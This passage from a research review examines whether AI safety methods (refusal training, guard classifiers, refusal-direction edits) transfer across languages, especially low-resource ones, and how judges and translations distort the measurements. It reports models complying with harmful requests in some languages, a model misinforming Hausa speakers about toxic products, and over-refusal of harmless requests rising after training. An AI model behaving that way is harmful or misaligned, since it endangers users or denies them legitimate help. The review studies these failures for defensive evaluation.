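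A more capable filter did not help much in Arabic or Hindi. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, the average AUC for ranking hateful statements above harmless ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Switching to the mode that counts "controversial" content as unsafe, rather than safe as in these results, would not solve the problem either. In that mode, the smallest version flagged 78–85% of the harmless statements in ten languages and 68% in Hindi.

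The filters often miss hateful statements and flag harmless ones, but the results don't establish that vocabulary is to blame. The keyword list separated hateful from harmless English statements no better than chance, while the 8B Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard reached AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87, so they must use much more than individual words. They may score near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi simply because they interpret those texts poorly. Both guards are also meant for requests to chatbots, so testing them on isolated hateful statements falls outside their intended use.

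All three authors have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in this view of the problem. They disclose these ties and acknowledge that their main proposal is untested. Testing it would require matched conversations in many languages, such as the stranger's message and the brother's, and they know of no public dataset of these for grooming, coercion or fraud.

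## Why low-resource languages complicate both options

Shared safety methods tend to work least well in the languages a model is weakest in, because they rely on the model's ability to interpret a request. These languages therefore most need a method of their own, but they are often the hardest to build one for. A method for Amharic, for example, takes people who can write and label Amharic prompts, a good translation system and an accurate judge, and languages with little text usually lack these too.

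### What a low-resource language lacks

Researchers apply the term "low-resource" to languages in very different situations. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) analysed 150 papers about such languages and found that the term can refer to four things:

1. Social and political conditions, such as poverty or a language's absence from schools, government and the media.
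2. Human and digital resources, meaning native speakers, linguists, researchers and access to devices.
3. Artifacts, such as datasets, software and written descriptions of the language.
4. Agency, or how much say speakers have over the technology that others build for their language.

Languages with similar amounts of data can differ greatly in other ways. Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both in class 1 of Joshi and colleagues' scale. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers and is endangered, but it has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. A developer could probably hire people in Greenland to write safety data. Writing hundreds of harmful prompts in Cherokee would take up the time of a very small group. Nigatu and colleagues also doubt that collecting more data from so few speakers would solve the language's problems.

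Having many speakers does not guarantee much data either. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has about 5 million and is in class 3, according to figures Ivanova compiled. Yoruba mainly lacks software and infrastructure rather than speakers, so a developer building a Yoruba safety method would have many potential annotators. Belarusian has more data, but many people in Belarus use Russian in daily life, at school and in the media.

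### How the choice of languages can decide a result

Researchers disagree about which languages are low-resource. Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource because it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, while RefusEU counts it as low-resource. If a method worked in Polish, Aziz and colleagues would report success in a high-resource language, and RefusEU would report success in a low-resource one.

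The choice of low-resource languages can change a study's conclusion. The study that called the refusal direction universal included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. It described Polish and Thai in a footnote as mid- or low-resource, but Ivanova points out that they are in classes 4 and 3. Her own results would have supported a universal method if she had added only Belarusian, where the English direction prevented nearly all harmful answers, but would have counted against one if she had added only Tajik.

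The results of safety training differ in the same way. English-only training worked well in Slovak and Latvian, but Shen and colleagues found that training in high-resource languages did not help in Hausa, Igbo or Kamba. The models and training methods also differed, so the languages may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a claim that a method "works in low-resource languages" is of little use without the names of those languages.

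Most of the evidence comes from languages with plenty of data. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and counted how many safety datasets include at least one language from each class. The table shows these counts alongside the number of speakers in each class.

| Class | Speakers | Safety datasets with at least one language from the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least data) | 1.0 billion | 7.7% |
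| 1 | 1.0 billion | 20.5% |
| 2 | 300 million | 28.2% |
| 3 | 1.1 billion | 48.7% |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 69.2% |
| 5 (most data) | 2.5 billion | 89.7% |

These figures overstate the coverage of the lower classes, because a dataset counts as covering a class if it includes just one of that class's languages. Together, the datasets cover 111 languages, and some, including Burmese and Tagalog, appear only once.

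Coverage of African languages is especially thin. In their August 2026 review of 50 studies, Lemofouet and colleagues list three African benchmarks. One measures refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another is UbuntuGuard, and the third mainly tests whether models answer truthfully. English dominates every kind of study they reviewed, including work on training methods and attacks. The review included only papers written in English, so it may have missed work published locally.

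### Words split into many pieces

Tokenization may be an obstacle to both kinds of method. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* measured how many tokens its translated prompts used per word of the English originals. The ratio was 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, and 1.15 and 9.19 with Aya Expanse's.

Splitting words into many tokens could make harm harder to detect. Many methods read the activation at the last token of a prompt, which has to reflect everything before it. When words are split into eight or nine pieces, the evidence of harm is spread over many more tokens, and each piece means little by itself. A classifier trained specifically on Telugu would have the same problem, because the model would still use the same tokenizer.

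The evidence that splitting words into more tokens weakens the classifier is mixed. The more tokens a language needed per word, the more accuracy the English-trained classifier tended to lose on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The correlation was 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya, but only the Aya correlation was statistically significant. Hindi doesn't fit the pattern. In Qwen it needed slightly more tokens per word than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), but the classifier lost far less accuracy in Hindi. Although Amharic needed many more tokens per word in Aya than in Qwen (8.06 against 5.16), its AUC dropped slightly less in Aya.

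Splitting is therefore probably only part of the cause. The paper suggests adding vocabulary for the affected languages and repeating the test. Adding vocabulary would be a language-specific fix to the model itself, so only someone able to retrain the model could do it.

### Translators, annotators and judges

Machine translation is the cheapest source of safety data, but translation systems learn from texts available in two languages. Peppin and colleagues note that it is often hard to find enough good texts of this kind. Translation therefore tends to be worst for low-resource languages, where developers depend on it most.

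One way to check a translation is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* did this with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share. French scored 72.8, Swahili 61.9 and Amharic 55.5. But Mandarin scored only 62.4, so a low score does not necessarily mean a language has few resources. The check can also miss a prompt that reads badly to a native speaker but translates back into good English.

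Removing bad translations can help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered examples were at least as useful for training as 200,000 unfiltered ones. But filtering requires an automatic quality score that works in the language, and Hindi has much better tools for this than Twi or Kamba.

Developers can also have a language model write new examples, but this works only if the model writes the language well. Aakanksha and colleagues expanded 600 prompts by native speakers into 5,457 training examples this way. Data from native speakers is also of little use for training a model that cannot handle the language. The researchers had to leave out about 1,000 prompts each in Serbian and Filipino because the model they were training did not cover those languages.

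Even checking a translation can be difficult without native speakers, as Ivanova found with Bashkir. She also warns that publishing harmful prompts in poorly protected languages could make misuse easier. Researchers have to weigh this risk against the need for shared test data to compare methods.

Automatic judges reduce the need for annotators, and Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 23 of the 43 studies used language models as judges. But these judges are less reliable in some languages. In the tests of LASA, for example, GPT-4o agreed with human labels much less often in Swahili than overall.

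A poor judge can hide the effect of a good mitigation. Suppose a mitigation lowers the true unsafe response rate in Swahili from 10% to 2%. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will report these results:

- Before: 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17%
- After: 0.80 × 2% + 0.10 × 98% = 11.4%

The mitigation prevented four-fifths of the harmful answers but appears to have prevented only a third. If the judge is accurate in English, the same improvement would look much larger there, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the method had failed to transfer to Swahili. A judge that misses most harmful answers would instead make Swahili look safe even before the mitigation. Native speakers can correct both errors by labelling a sample of the answers, so testing even a fully language-agnostic method requires some native speakers.

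### When incomprehension looks like safety

A model can have a low unsafe response rate in a language because it cannot answer properly. In Shen and colleagues' tests, Llama 2's chat version gave unsafe responses only about 21% of the time in low-resource languages because most of its replies were irrelevant.

Suppose a later version gives relevant replies as often in Hausa and Igbo as in high-resource languages (90.8% of the time), but is no better at refusing, and 57.0% of those replies are still harmful. The unsafe response rate in the low-resource languages would be 0.908 × 57.0%, or about 52%. Users would get useful answers to ordinary questions far more often, but the model would also be two and a half times as likely to give a harmful answer to a harmful request.

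In practice the increase might be smaller, because a model that understands a language better may also recognise more harm in it. LASA's classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model knew more Swahili. But a model that recognises harm does not always refuse, so developers who improve a model's Hausa should test its safety in Hausa again. Retesting matters more as new models get better at low-resource languages.

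Some harms come from answers to harmless questions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, writing in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A model that could not write Hausa would not have misled anyone this way, but it also could not have helped a Hausa speaker with a health question. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not fix this because the question is harmless, and the model needs correct information about local products to answer it safely.

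### What tailoring for 100 languages would cost

Aakanksha and colleagues collected about 900 native-written prompts per language, so matching that for 100 languages would take 90,000 prompts. The latent gate of Aziz and colleagues would take 6,400 at 64 examples per language, about a fourteenth as many. Even one or two examples of each kind often improved their classifier.

But the total of 90,000 includes test prompts, unlike the total of 6,400. Aakanksha and colleagues used only 100 of the prompts in each language to create training data and kept the rest for testing. Aziz and colleagues needed test prompts in addition to the 64 examples.

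| | Prompts by native speakers | Calibration of a shared method |
|---|---|---|
| To build the mitigation, per language | 100 | 64 |
| To test it, per language | about 800 | 1,072 |
| To build it for 100 languages | 10,000 | 6,400 |
| To test it for 100 languages | about 80,000 | 107,200 |
| Source of the prompts | native speakers | mostly machine translation |

Both projects used most of their prompts for testing, which a developer would need to do with either kind of method. Calibration saves work mainly by letting developers use machine-translated prompts, and it also avoids retraining the model.

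A developer could test with fewer prompts, but the results would be less precise. If a model actually refuses 80% of harmful prompts, a test with 32 of them will usually give a rate between about 66% and 94%. With 800 prompts, the range is about 77% to 83%. The developer also needs separate prompts for choosing the threshold, because reusing the same ones would not test it fairly.

The cheaper option also leaves out local harms, because translation can't produce prompts about them. If local harms made up the same share of the 90,000 native-written prompts as they do in Aya Red-teaming, about 30,000 of those prompts would cover them.

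A shared method may still catch some of these harms. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, which mixes local and general harms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts let through, so guessing scores 0.5. The best classifier for Gemma scored 0.902, but one for Llama scored only 0.713. The Gemma result is encouraging, though it measures detection, not whether the model refuses.

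For a large AI company, finding suitable writers in every language and building models and judges that understand what they write are probably bigger obstacles than money. If each native-written prompt took ten minutes, including the labels and English translation its writer also supplied, 900 prompts for one language would take 150 hours, about a month's work for one person. All 100 languages would take 15,000 hours. A leading developer could pay for this, though a university team might struggle to.

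### Borrowing from related languages

Developers could reduce the work by building one method for each group of languages. Language family is an obvious way to group them, because related languages often share vocabulary and grammar. Training experiments have given mixed results, with good transfer between Spanish and Portuguese but weaker transfer from Lithuanian to Latvian.

Ivanova's results suggest that a shared script may matter too. Belarusian is close to Russian and uses a similar alphabet, and the model refused most harmful requests in it. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, which has plenty of text, yet the model rarely refused in Tajik. Tajik uses Cyrillic while Persian uses the Arabic script, so the model may be unable to apply much of what it learned from Persian to Tajik. Rewriting the Tajik prompts in Persian script would be a simple way to test this.

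Unrelated languages can share a safety method. Aziz and colleagues studied six low-resource languages from five families; only Swahili and Yoruba share one. At least in Gemma, calibration examples from one language often worked in the others, sometimes better than in their own language. Aziz and colleagues suggest that transfer depends less on matching the languages than on the prompts in the target language.

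Developers can instead group languages by how a model represents them. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CREST, a guard model trained on a small set of languages chosen using such clusters, and report that its protection generalised broadly. They also describe SEALGuard, which covers South-East Asian languages and defended against 48% more attacks than Llama Guard. A regional guard can cover local harms that neighbouring countries share, even if their languages are unrelated.

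Grouping by family also helps some languages much more than others. Developers can use Russian resources for Belarusian, but Yoruba has no close relative with similar resources. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, 84.6% of safety datasets include an Indo-European language. About a fifth include one from the Niger-Congo family, to which Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu belong, and fewer than 11% include a Dravidian language such as Tamil or Telugu.

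### Data projects led by speakers

Some of the missing data could come from projects run by speakers. Nigatu and colleagues recommend grassroots organisations such as Masakhane, where researchers who speak different African languages build language technology together. Such groups can also bring in speakers who are not researchers. The AmericasNLP and AfricaNLP workshops help people working on neglected languages to collaborate. A safety project could use these networks to find annotators and to ask which harms matter most to speakers.

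Giving speakers more control may mean collecting less data. In a speech project for Kanien'kéha (Mohawk), researchers recorded 24 hours of audio, but community members said that using the voices of people who had died would be inappropriate. The final collection contained 3.46 hours from one speaker. Safety researchers will probably face similar objections, since they ask people to write insults and threats about their own communities and often publish the results.

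## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Swahili. Supporters of language-specific methods could conclude that Swahili needs its own safety data. Supporters of a shared method could reply that the model needs more safety training in general, and that Swahili speakers would benefit along with everyone else. The refusal rates can't settle this, because at least five things could have lowered the Swahili one:

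1. The model refuses so unreliably that any added difficulty makes it comply.
2. Swahili is hard for most models, perhaps because they have seen little Swahili text.
3. Some of the requests are harder to recognise as harmful in Swahili than in English.
4. A translator changed what the requests mean.
5. The judge mislabelled the answers.

If a model is generally unreliable, more safety training in any language might fix it. If some requests are hard only in Swahili, the model probably needs Swahili examples. Mistakes by the translator or the judge are faults in the test, so no mitigation can fix them.

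A low unsafe response rate can mean that a model is safe or that it did not understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports tests of six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, in which people labelled both comprehension and harm. Where the models understood little, they appeared safe largely because they failed to engage with the request.

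### How a test can create or reverse a gap

The choice of prompts can determine whether English looks safer than other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on prompts from two English collections, HarmBench and WildGuardMix, and used the same judge for both. On HarmBench, the model gave unsafe answers to 6.5% of the English originals and 4.2% of the translated versions. On WildGuardMix, it did so for 0.8% of the originals and 3.2% of the translated versions. The English rates are based on only a few unsafe answers (13 out of 200 on HarmBench), and the translated versions had some of their harmful words replaced, so neither comparison isolates the effect of language.

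The choice of judge model can also reverse the gap between languages. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models relabel a sample of answers. For Apertus-8B on HarmBench, unsafe answers were 4.1 percentage points more common in translation than in English according to their main judge, but 1.6 points less common according to Llama Guard 4. Yet fine-tuning on the researchers' multilingual safety data made the model safer according to all three judges. Comparisons of a model before and after a mitigation may therefore be more reliable than comparisons between languages.

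Absolute failure rates from different studies are barely comparable. Zhao and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B failed on 31.9% of MultiJail prompts on average, and that MPO reduced this to 6.0%. Neuwinger and colleagues found average unsafe response rates outside English of 3.3% for the same model and 3.9% for a released MPO version, so by their measure MPO did not improve safety. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from Zhao and colleagues' broader definition of failure, which includes irrelevant replies.

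Translating the answers for the judge causes further errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares harm labels for 163 answers from tests with Igbo requests, before and after translation. The share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%, and more than a quarter of the labels changed. Researchers can at least measure such problems by having people check the judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in ten languages that used the rate at which human annotators disagreed with the judge as one of its main measures.

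### A statistical model of refusal

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the causes of unsafe answers statistically. It adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In the paper, language models take the place of students and harmful requests take the place of exam questions.

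The study tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each of MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 rated the responses for safety, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its ratings 93% and 97% of the time.

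The probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The terms $\theta$ and $\delta$ describe how safe the model is, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ describe how hard it is to respond safely. English is the reference language, so its $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero. The remedies in the table follow from what each term measures, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

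| Term | What it measures | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The model's general safety | More or better safety training, in whichever language works best |
| $\delta$ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language | Training this model in the language |
| $\beta$ | How hard the request is, even in English | More examples of that type of harm |
| $\gamma$ | How hard the language is for models in general | More pretraining text, a better tokenizer or a separate threshold |
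| $\tau$ | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict | Checking the translation, then adding local examples |
| $\alpha$ | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | None, but it helps researchers choose test prompts |

In an invented example, a request has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and a model has $\theta = 2$. In English, the probability of a safe response is $\sigma(2 - 0.5) = \sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82. In another language, $\delta = -0.2$, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\tau = 1.2$, so the model's safety is 1.8, the difficulty is 2.0, and the probability is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 0.45. If $\tau$ were zero, the probability would be $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.73. Most of the gap between the two languages therefore comes from $\tau$, which is specific to this request in this language.

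A general remedy may still work better than a local one. General safety training that raised $\theta$ from 2 to 3.7 would bring the other language to 0.82 and English to 0.96. That would help speakers of the other language more than removing $\tau$ would, although a gap would remain. An experiment is needed to find out which remedy works better for the same effort, because the formula can only help identify where a failure comes from.

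The responses alone cannot separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$, because adding 1 to a language's $\gamma$ and subtracting 1 from all its $\tau$ values leaves every prediction the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave most consistently across languages, and assumed that their $\tau$ values were close to zero. The method also pushes the other $\tau$ values towards zero unless there is strong evidence that they differ from it. In simulations, the method chose good anchors when about equal numbers of prompts were harder and easier in other languages, but it did worse than choosing at random when half of all prompts were harder and none were easier.

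### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, but English was also the least safe language for 6 of 16 models when Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration of each. On XSafety, English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight from the GPT family.

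Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference between English and Bengali was much larger in the versions that do not reason before answering (35.4% and 18.8%) than in those that do (10.0% and 6.8%). The non-reasoning versions also had the lowest general safety, $\theta$, of all the models tested. Their developer would probably prevent more harm by improving refusal in general than by adding Bengali examples.

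These results raise a concern about any shared method that treats English as the standard. MPO, for example, could spread the weakness to other languages unless developers choose another source language, as Zhao and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-7B.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a small model look for replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of replies overall and about 4% of those in Javanese. Leaving these out changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. However, the check counted any reply that engaged with the content as genuine, so it could have missed cases in which Grok misread a request and gave a harmless answer. Zhang and colleagues did not audit the other families this way.

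Other studies have found the same pattern in other models. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English prompts but 5.3% of the translated versions. In Lee and colleagues' tests of jailbreaks without local references, 12 of 14 models had lower harm scores in Korean than in English. When the researchers counted only answers that were not refusals, the Korean scores were again lower for 12 of the 14. The models may have been more careful in Korean, or less able to give useful instructions.

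Zhang and colleagues don't know why some models do worst in English. They think it unlikely that translating the prompts from English weakened them, because the pattern also appeared on XSafety, whose translations came from a different process. But XSafety's prompts are still translations, so a test written from scratch in several languages would be more convincing.

### What the other findings do and don't support

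Zhang and colleagues also report that safety has one main dimension, meaning that models that refuse one type of harm well tend to refuse others well. In their analysis of MultiJail, the largest factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next. On XSafety it was 3.3 times as strong, just above their cutoff of 3. They infer that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, which would favour a shared method. But the same pattern would appear if some developers trained more thoroughly against every type of harm. The finding also concerns types of harm, not languages, and MultiJail contains few harms that depend on local knowledge.

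Their formula predicted responses fairly well even in a language left out of the data, ranking safe responses above unsafe ones with an AUC of 0.875. Simpler predictions based on each language's average were no better than chance. With no data from a language, the formula has to rely mainly on the model's general safety and the difficulty of the request in other languages, so both seem to matter a great deal in every language. This supports training models for general safety, although it doesn't show that such training would close the gap in a particular language.

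Differences specific to one request in one language were most common in low-resource languages. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but some of the largest values clearly came from bad translations. The Bengali version of a request to "hot-wire a car" asks how to warm one up, and only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 highest $\tau$ values, each in a different language. Zhang and colleagues found that large gaps were concentrated in categories such as theft and weapons, but the result for theft, at least, depends heavily on this prompt.

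The 1% figure may also understate the effect of translation. If every Javanese prompt were slightly mistranslated, the formula would attribute most of the effect to $\gamma$, because all the prompts would share it. Comparing prompts within Javanese would not reveal the problem. Native speakers found noticeable errors in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they rated, although human translators had produced the dataset.

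Some large gaps were not caused by bad translation. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme $\tau$ values and judged that 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as an American racial slur or a reference to the FBI. This is weak evidence for local methods, because it shows that American prompts can produce unusual results in other languages, but not that models miss harms that originate outside the US.

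All the prompts are translations from English, so the study provides little evidence about local harm. It also used no paired harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as mostly harmless, yet a model gets credit for refusing even these, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

None of the ten languages is very small, as is common in this field. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models. Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models, most of them the smaller and cheaper members of their families, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

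Welo Data tested 10 leading models in 79 languages and found that their safety protections do not reliably transfer between languages, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*. The company supplies multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

### Experiments that could decide between the views

The question concerns what happens when developers add a mitigation, so larger surveys of existing models will not settle it. The table lists experiments for which the two views predict different results.

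| Experiment | Result if a shared method is enough | Result if languages need their own | Done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on equal amounts of English, target-language or mixed safety data | All three protect speakers of the target language about equally | Target-language data protects them clearly better | Partly, in 12 European languages, without a mix of equal size |
| Leave some languages and their close relatives out of training | Safety improves about as much in them as in the trained languages | Safety improves much less in them | Partly, but many of the languages had relatives in training |
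| Test native-written local harms beside translated ones | Training on global harms works about equally well against both | Local harms persist until training includes local examples | Partly, in six languages and one model |
| Change the shared and the language-specific parts of a network separately | Changing the shared parts restores refusal in every language | Some languages also need changes to their own parts | Partly, mostly in models with under 10 billion parameters |
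| Repeat the tests on small and large models | The shared method falls little short at any size, or less as models grow | The shortfall persists in large models | Rarely |
| Count refusals of harmless requests in every language | The shared method adds few false refusals anywhere | The shared method adds many in some languages | In a minority of studies |

A fair test would compare training on one language with training on a mix of languages, using the same total amount of data. Krasnodębska and colleagues came closest to this when they trained a model on each of 12 languages separately, but their mixed training set was 12 times as large as each single-language set. An equal-sized mix would contain about 240 examples per language instead of 2,889. The test would also need to include languages such as Igbo or Khmer, where the two views differ most. Wu and Brandao's experiment, which added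 Italian to English data, can't settle what would happen in those languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained three models on safety data in English and 43 other languages, then tested them in 16 languages left out of that data. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses to translated prompts.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Left-out languages, before | Left-out languages, after |
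|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

This is strong evidence for transfer, although it comes from training in dozens of languages, not from English alone. Some of the left-out languages had an advantage. Bosnian, for example, is very close to Croatian and Serbian, which were in the training data. But the method also worked in Basque, which has no known relatives. Llama's unsafe response rate in Basque fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

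Two failures do not show up in the averages. Apertus's unsafe response rate in Hausa, which was not in the training data, fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. Perhaps Olmo had understood too little Amharic before the training to give dangerous answers. Researchers should therefore report each language separately and measure comprehension as well as safety.

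Aakanksha and colleagues compared training only on local harms with training only on global harms, but used the same six languages for both. A better test would also vary the language. Researchers could describe prejudice against the Badjao in the Philippines in English training examples, then test the model in Filipino. If the English examples worked as well as Filipino ones, the model would have needed local knowledge but no training data in the local language. A single shared model could then protect people from local harms, provided someone local had supplied the facts.

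Replacing a few generic words with local ones is not enough to tell the two views apart. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same templates with either generic or local terms, models gave unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded with either set of terms succeeded with both. Local terms might reveal separate weaknesses, but some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with culture, because different generic terms in the same template also produced different results.

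Gaikwad proposes a test of whether developers need local people to find these harms. It would compare an automated attacker that works from an English-centred list of harms with testers who know the place. If the attacker found local harms as often as the testers did, this would count against his view that developers need outside evaluators.

The measurements by Oppong and colleagues show only correlation. To test what causes the failures, researchers could add the shared direction, the language's own direction and a random one inside the network, all at the same strength. They should do this at several layers, since Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer differs between languages. If the shared direction restored refusals in Bashkir as effectively as Bashkir's own direction did, language-specific editing would have little advantage.

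Some studies have done parts of this. Banerjee and colleagues compared a shared edit (SoteriaU) with language-specific edits (Soteria), but they used every test language to determine the shared edit. *Safety Kernel* (2026) restricts safety fine-tuning to neurons that several languages share. Unsafe responses became less common in all five languages that were not used to find those neurons, including Javanese and Vietnamese. The study also compared the shared neurons with an equally large set chosen for English alone, which is the kind of control that such experiments need.

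**Model size.** Larger models might make separate methods unnecessary if they connect languages better, but existing results don't show a simple trend. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, English-only training did better on average than training in all 12 languages for the 8B model, but worse for the 70B model. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two sizes of Apertus before adding their own safety training. On WildGuardMix, the 8B model's unsafe response rate rose from 4.3% in English to 10.5% in translation, and the 70B model's rose from 3.2% to 14.2%. A proper test would use at least three sizes of one model family, with the same pretraining data and mitigation.

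Every experiment needs to include harmless requests in every language, because checking for false refusals only in English can miss an increase in other languages. On HarmBench, Neuwinger and colleagues' full training procedure reduced Olmo's average unsafe response rate outside English from 21.5% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that Olmo refused rose from 2.7% to 19.8% outside English, while staying at about 10% in English.

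The same problem makes one of the most impressive examples of transfer hard to interpret. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a released version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU, which covers only European languages. Its unsafe response rate was 0.0% on MultiJail's Bengali, Swahili and Javanese prompts. This could be nearly perfect transfer, or the model could be refusing almost everything in those languages. Testing it on a few hundred harmless prompts in those languages would show which explanation is right.

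Many benchmarks have too few prompts to compare two good mitigations. If one method leaves 6% of responses unsafe and another leaves 3%, a test with 315 prompts per method would miss the difference more than half the time, while a test with 1,000 per method would detect it about nine times out of ten. Researchers should also run each prompt several times, especially in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models more often refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.
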